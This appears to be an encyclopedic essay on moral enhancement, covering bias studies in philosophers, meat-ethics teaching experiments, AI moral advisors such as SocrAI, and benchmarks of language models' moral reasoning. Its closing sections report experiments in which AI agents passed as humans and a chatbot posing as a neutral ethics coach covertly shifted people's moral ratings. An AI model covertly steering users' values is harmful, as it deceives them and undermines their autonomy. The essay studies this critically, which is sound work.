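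Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, did this with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway boxcar by causing one person's death. In one version (Switch), the person diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one man. In the other, the person puts someone in the boxcar's path, either by pushing them (Push) or by dropping them through a trapdoor (Drop).

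Among all participants, 24% rated Push and Switch as equally bad when they saw Switch first, and 45% did when they saw it second. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. The order affected philosophers' answers about as much as everyone else's. The effects tended to be slightly smaller in philosophers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the effects tended to be larger in philosophers who specialised in ethics. Of these specialists, 26% rated the two cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second.

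Participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, 800 people were expected to die of a disease. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. When the researchers described the outcomes of the first scenario in terms of deaths, 79% of philosophers and 83% of non-philosophers chose the gamble. When the researchers described the same outcomes in terms of people saved, only 32% of philosophers and 43% of non-philosophers did.

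Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked a random half of the participants to reflect on arguments for and against each judgment and on other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long over the trolley cases, but the order and wording of the cases swayed them just as much as the other participants. Familiarity with the problems, self-reported expertise and previously stable opinions made no detectable difference either.

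These results are awkward for Schaefer and Savulescu, who used the wording of a question as an example of something that uncontroversially shouldn't affect one's opinion. On either definition of bias, most of these philosophers were presumably biased despite their training. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed the findings about order.

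The experiment measured judgments about hypothetical cases, not behaviour, and did not randomly assign people to train as philosophers. It tested only resistance to two kinds of bias, on a few well-known puzzle cases. Some readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the wording relevant. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation, partly because experts should know that the numbers are meant to be exact.

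Philosophers may still reason better in other ways. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophy graduate students were much better than comparison groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. They also cite a study in which undergraduates who took a 40-hour course in formal logic did not improve on a standard test of conditional reasoning. The first result suggests that someone can be good at logic and still be biased, and the second suggests that logic classes may do little to improve logical reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback, or changes to how choices are presented, might work better for reducing bias.

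### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

Assigning students to different lessons makes it easier to tell whether the teaching caused a change. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, did this with 1,332 students in four philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. One group read an article against eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a video with factory farm footage. The other group did the same kind of work on charitable giving.

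Two of the researchers, Cokelet and Singer, expected students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because earlier surveys had found that philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong but reported eating about as much of it.

About a week later, 43% of the meat ethics group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. To measure behaviour as well as judgment, the researchers examined 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat ethics group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. In a smaller test with restaurant vouchers, 10% of each group chose a meal without meat or fish.

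The assignment was only partly random, and all the teaching assistants who taught meat ethics were vegetarians who knew the hypotheses. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, therefore repeated the study with 730 students and both vegetarian and non-vegetarian assistants. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% before the class to 54% after it. Meat's share of the larger purchases fell from 51% to 42%, while a comparison group of students outside these classes showed no change. Schwitzgebel announced the result in a blog post, *Yep, It Replicates!* (2021).

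The purchase data came from only 113 of the students, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The effect may also fade. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, who taught economics students about meat's effects on the climate and on health. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of those students' purchases, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year.

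These experiments are good evidence that a short piece of ethics teaching can change what students think and do, but much weaker evidence that it makes their moral judgments more reliable. The students might have changed because they followed the argument, learned new facts about farms or picked up their teachers' attitudes. In the second experiment, opinions changed by similar amounts in the half of the classes that watched the farm footage and the half that didn't. But students whose teaching assistants said they were vegetarian condemned meat more than students whose assistants said they weren't.

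The assigned reading also argued for only one side, although the assistants discussed both. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it think that people should eat less factory-farmed meat. That made the results easier to interpret, but anyone who counts the change as an improvement is relying on a substantive moral claim. A reader who thinks nothing is wrong with eating meat could conclude from the same receipts that the class had made the students' judgment worse.

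## AI assistants built to improve moral reasoning

Schaefer and Savulescu had in mind lessons, better selection of jurors and committee members, and perhaps one day biomedical means, but they did not propose using AI. Other philosophers applied their idea to AI, where people already disagreed about what a moral assistant should do. An artificial moral advisor recommends actions based on values the user has chosen, while a Socratic assistant questions users about their moral reasoning and leaves the answer to them.

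### Advisors that recommend actions

Savulescu and Maslen proposed an early AI advisor in 2015. As Lara describes it in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, the user would rank basic values from a list, and the system would recommend actions that fit the ranking. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Giubilini and Savulescu based their advisor on the philosopher Roderick Firth's idea of a perfectly impartial judge. It would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but it would start from the user's own principles. They argue that this would increase people's autonomy and help them bring their principles into line with their judgments about particular cases.

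In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) illustrate the hope for such assistants with the example of a user who wants to become more altruistic. The advisor might tell her to give away most of her disposable income, which could make her reconsider how altruistic she wants to be.

Lara expects much less reflection than this. Users choose their values at the start, without having to think hard about them, and afterwards they only accept or reject the advice. They don't need to understand how it follows from their values, so without the advisor they would probably decide as they did before. They may also become less willing to reconsider their values if they believe a reliable computer is guiding them. Savulescu and Maslen conceded that their system might encourage deference more than "deep reflection".

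Lara's alternative draws partly on *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, which Savulescu co-wrote, as he did the advisor proposals that Lara uses it against. The advisor is meant to improve people's decisions, while procedural moral enhancement is meant to improve their ability to make them, so the two projects don't strictly conflict. A doctor with ten minutes to decide might reasonably want the advisor, but it would improve her own capacities only if she went back over its reasoning afterwards.

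An advisor that applies a user's values will also apply bad ones. Giubilini and Savulescu would therefore set limits, such as never advising anyone to kill or steal. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, object that whoever sets these limits takes a moral position. The limits can also be wrong. In Huck Finn's Missouri, a rule against theft would have counted against helping Jim escape slavery.

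### Values that change

Liu and colleagues argue that advisors wrongly treat a user's values as fixed. Someone might set up an advisor, then watch the video of George Floyd's murder and come to care much more about racial justice. By the time she thought of changing the settings, she could already have acted on outdated advice. They think more frequent updates wouldn't fully solve this, because people partly construct their values in response to the situation they are in, so a user could never enter "true" values free of bias.

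This argument is convincing for values that change with experience, but less so for other kinds of variation. Many of the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment chose differently depending on whether a question mentioned deaths or survivors. An advisor that pointed this out would help them.

Liu and colleagues also point out that deciding whether to follow the advice is a moral judgment, subject to all the usual biases. They cite studies in which people were more willing to act on an AI's verdict when it matched their existing moral and political views. If users treat an advisor this way, it will mostly reassure them, and one that learns from what they accept will get better at reassuring them. Liu and colleagues think a Socratic assistant might suit people better, and it might, but a user can dismiss an unwelcome question as easily as unwelcome advice.

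### SocrAI and the six capacities

Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant in 2020, and Lara developed it the following year under the name SocrAI. The user gives a tentative answer to a moral question, SocrAI questions it and points out possible mistakes, and the user then defends or revises it. With the voter who wants to punish every corrupt politician except her favourite, SocrAI would ask how her beliefs fit together and let her decide which to give up. Lara expects people who practise this to learn to examine their own answers without the assistant.

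Lara says that SocrAI's criteria overlap with Schaefer and Savulescu's on logic, concepts and facts. The match is closest on logical competence, since SocrAI would train people to follow logical rules and spot fallacies. Like Schaefer and Savulescu, Lara wants concepts to be precise, but he also wants users to learn what the main ethical theories imply about the issue, which requires someone to decide which theories are the main ones. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, say that Lara and Deckers's assistant points towards substantive moral content when it assesses whether a judgment is ethically plausible, even if it presents the material neutrally.

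SocrAI would check users' claims against the facts by searching large amounts of data quickly. This would make their next judgment better informed, but it wouldn't necessarily make them better at finding things out, which is part of what Schaefer and Savulescu mean by empirical competence. Lara suggests that users could pause the conversation at any time to ask where a claim comes from and how authoritative the source is. This is more promising because it would give them practice in deciding whom to believe.

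Lara added empathy in 2021 and, like Schaefer and Savulescu, did not include a wish to help as part of it. SocrAI would use virtual reality to put users in another person's position, giving them a virtual body that moves as they move. This makes it much easier for them to imagine that position, but it may not help the man who thinks homosexuality is immoral, since a headset would not change his own values.

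Lara doesn't name bias avoidance among the overlaps, though SocrAI would cover part of it in another way. It would monitor users' bodies, mental states and surroundings, and warn them about anything likely to impair their judgment, such as tiredness, heat or noise (examples Lara takes from Savulescu and Maslen). A tired magistrate could postpone sentencing after such a warning, but SocrAI wouldn't warn a well-rested magistrate about his racism. It could still question him about his own standards, which would help only if he was breaking them.

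Lara and Deckers also wanted the assistant to advise people on how to carry out their decisions. Schaefer and Savulescu propose no equivalent because they leave out weakness of will.

SocrAI is least able to improve users' openness to revision. Lara hopes that users will be less defensive with an assistant that has no doctrine to teach. He compares SocrAI to the midwife in Plato's *Theaetetus*, who helps others give birth to their own ideas. In Plato's early dialogues, by contrast, the people Socrates questions often become hostile. Lara accepts that SocrAI will appeal only to people who already share, to some extent, Socrates' belief that an unexamined life is not worth living. Dogmatic people, who have the most to gain, can close the program. A school that required its pupils to use SocrAI still couldn't make them take the questions seriously.

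### Whether a neutral assistant trains sophists

Lara considers the objection that an assistant with no moral standard of its own can only make people better at arguing, whatever their position. SocrAI would then be closer to the sophists, the professional teachers of rhetoric whom Plato criticised, than to Socrates. Lara replies that requiring consistency, precise concepts and respect for the facts would rule out many widely accepted moral positions. Several incompatible positions would remain, and he welcomes this because people can more easily work out their own values if they see a range of defensible ones.

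This is close to Schaefer and Savulescu's answer to "garbage in, garbage out" and has the same weakness, since some bad positions may survive as well. It also assumes that users will apply the criteria to their own arguments, rather than become sophists who use them only to find flaws in other people's.

The technology could make this worse. Lara hoped to build on IBM's Project Debater, which debates with humans, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model. He acknowledged that such systems are designed to argue as convincingly as possible, and that developers would have to redirect them towards Socratic ends.

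### Machine conversation since GPT-3

In 2021 Lara thought human teachers were still much better at conversation than virtual assistants, which missed nuances and anything left unsaid. This made talking to the assistants slow and sometimes ineffective. He also expected SocrAI to cost too much for many people at first.

Neither is much of an obstacle now. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) placed GPT-5 agents posing as humans in ten-minute text discussions of a moral dilemma, and fewer than three in ten people with an AI teammate detected it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users.

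But most of these people are using general-purpose chatbots. Berber (2025), in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, knew of no tool built specifically for moral enhancement. Researchers have begun to build prototypes, such as the advisor made from several language models in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*.

### How well models reason about moral questions

An assistant that trains people's reasoning has to recognise good reasoning. Two recent sets of tests measured how well language models do this, and two experiments tested how talking to them affects people. None of the four studies cites Schaefer and Savulescu in its main text, so any connection with the six capacities is an interpretation the researchers did not offer.

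In August 2025 Galatolo and colleagues published an evaluation of 18 openly available models as moral assistants. They divided moral reasoning into two steps. First, a model turns an abstract value into a rule for the case at hand. If the value is sanctity and a terminally ill patient has asked a doctor for help to die, the rule might be to uphold the sanctity of life. Then the model checks whether an action fits the rule. At each step, the models had to produce their own reasoning and assess reasoning that the researchers had generated with two OpenAI models and that human judges had graded.

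The best model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, scored 62.19 out of 100 overall. When it produced its own reasoning, 70% of its attempts to derive a rule from a value passed, compared with 97% of its attempts to apply a rule. Nearly all the models showed the same weakness. Deriving a rule seems to depend more on conceptual understanding than on logic, which is worrying for anyone who wants a model to teach both skills. But the figures are rough, because an automatic grader marked the models' own reasoning and was right only about 75% of the time in tests. Galatolo and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before answering.

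*MOREBENCH* (October 2025) grades such models' reasoning as well as their answers. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. A model might meet a criterion by identifying a relevant consideration or explaining how it weighed one against another.

As a check, experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions about 30 of the dilemmas, and the two sets of arguments scored almost the same (0.53 and 0.55). This comes close to what a procedural approach needs, which is a way to grade reasoning without grading the conclusion. The grading isn't completely neutral, because the experts had to decide which considerations matter, and some criteria penalise harmful advice.

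The researchers tested 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on half of the dilemmas. On average, the models met 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations logically. The article's text gives lower averages (77.5% and 41.5%), but the figures here match its results for individual models. Developers have since released stronger models, so the scores are out of date. Models that were better at mathematics or coding were not noticeably better at moral reasoning, which is a good reason to test the new ones directly. The main scores also cover the models' working notes, which a user might never read.

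A model could get full marks on such tests without improving anyone else's judgment. *Limitations of Computational Morality* reports the philosopher Sven Nyholm's argument that AI can more easily help people act as if they had some special intelligence than truly enhance them. For example, a pupil who hands in a chatbot's excellent argument has not shown any skill at arguing.

### Whether people reason better with an AI

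Jin and colleagues tested people's reasoning directly. They recruited 217 university students online and put them in groups of three to discuss whether a self-driving car in an unavoidable accident should protect its passenger, protect the pedestrians or treat all lives equally. Some groups were entirely human. In the others, the third member was an AI that either supported people and sought consensus or questioned their ideas and raised alternatives.

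Human coders then found that 76% of participants' claims came with reasons or qualifications in the human groups, compared with 77% in groups with the contrarian AI and 86% in groups with the supportive one. Only the supportive AI's advantage over the human groups was statistically significant. Groups with either kind of AI also strayed less from their topic, which might mean they were more focused or explored fewer ideas.

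The benefit didn't clearly outlast the conversation. When the students later explained their decisions alone, those who had talked to an AI did not reliably give more complex justifications. About a fifth of all participants changed their decision, with no significant difference between the groups. Berber argues that methods aimed at people's reasoning should eventually produce better decisions too, but many students may have been right the first time, so a changed decision isn't necessarily a better one. For a procedural approach, the lack of a clear effect on students' later reasoning matters more than the lack of an effect on their decisions, though ten minutes is very little training.

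The experiment also raises a slight difficulty for Lara's proposal. The contrarian AI, which questioned people's assumptions much as SocrAI would, did not increase the share of well-supported claims. The AI that did increase it had a warm, human manner, whereas Lara wanted SocrAI to be emotionally cold and have no human form, because attachment could make users dependent on it or easier to manipulate.

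### A chatbot that steers by asking questions

An experiment from April 2026 shows why Lara's worry about manipulation is reasonable. Teng and colleagues asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were, from 1 to 9. One act was a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again.

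In half of these conversations, the chatbot discussed the act. Its instructions described it as an ethics coach with a "neutral position", but it was also told to secretly raise ratings below 5 and lower ratings above 5, mainly by using questions and comparisons. The other conversations were about harmless topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
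|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter rating (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient rating (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Conversation about a harmless topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants found the steering chatbot no less likeable than the other one, and no more or less convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that people didn't notice the influence, but these ratings are indirect evidence of that. The effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved was small and inconsistent.

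The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way on their own. The researchers found no such drift immediately after the conversations about harmless topics, so it probably doesn't explain the immediate changes. The lasting effect is less certain, because high ratings in the comparison group had also fallen two weeks later. The experiment also didn't include a moral discussion without steering, so some of the change might come from thinking about the act for five minutes.

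The experiment suggests that asking questions does not make an assistant neutral. To make a rating stricter, the chatbot was told to ask about things like foreseeable harm, and to make it more lenient, about things like the pressure the wrongdoer was under. SocrAI could reasonably ask any of these questions too. The experiment does not show that the participants reasoned badly. The chatbot was also told to make their ratings "more justified and more reflective", but the researchers did not measure whether it succeeded.

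Schaefer's distinction depends on the enhancer's intention, so steering people this way in order to improve them would be direct enhancement, even if it looked Socratic. A user who saw only one conversation would have trouble telling the difference. An auditor would have a better chance by comparing the questions an assistant asks users who start from opposite views.
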